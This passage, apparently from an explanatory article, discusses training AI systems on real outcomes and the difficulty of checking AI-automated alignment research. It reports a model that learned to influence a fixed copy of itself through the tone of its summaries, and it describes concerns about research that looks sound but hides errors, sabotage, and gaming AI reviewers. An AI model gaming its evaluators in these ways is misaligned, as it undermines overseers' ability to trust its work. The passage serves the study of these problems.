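Simulating the outcome doesn't clearly resolve the dilemma. Simulated hindsight made shopping assistants more honest, but a version of it brought cheating back in the loan experiment. In that version, a fixed copy of the model completed the task, and the result determined the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries.

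For twenty-year outcomes, the choice of whether to train on them is mostly theoretical, because no developer can wait that long. It matters more for results that arrive within weeks or months, such as sales, where a company that doesn't train on the outcome may lose business to a rival that does. Developers are most likely to abandon Drexler's limits in these cases. Late results could still help improve the graders' forecasts. If the results come from plans that the AI adviser did not write, it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

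### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of this work. But some mistakes in the research may become visible only when a far more capable system behaves badly, and by then it may be too late to correct that system.

In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how hard different kinds of alignment work are to evaluate. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks. Other work is ordinary experimental science, which other researchers can repeat and criticise. Conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate. For example, no test or experiment could now settle an argument that a training method will stay safe in systems much more capable than today's. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can safely do the experimental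 work first, and that the results will help people evaluate the conceptual work.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' safety plans, argued that people could not check an AI system's solutions to the most important problems well enough to rely on them. Paul Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. In early 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth worried less about deliberate sabotage than about plausible but poor work that developers would accept because they didn't understand the hard parts of the problem.

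Kirgis and colleagues' study partly supports Christiano's view. One of its two questions, about controlling the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults in the paper on that question. But those faults were fairly obvious, and nobody had trained the agents to satisfy the reviewers. Yudkowsky and Wentworth worry about research that looks good but contains a mistake its readers can't see. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training a system against an AI reviewer could make such papers more common.

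Researchers could test reviewers by planting subtle mistakes in good alignment papers and counting how many the reviewers catch, both before and after training a system to win their approval. This would measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of mistakes that people already know how to plant.
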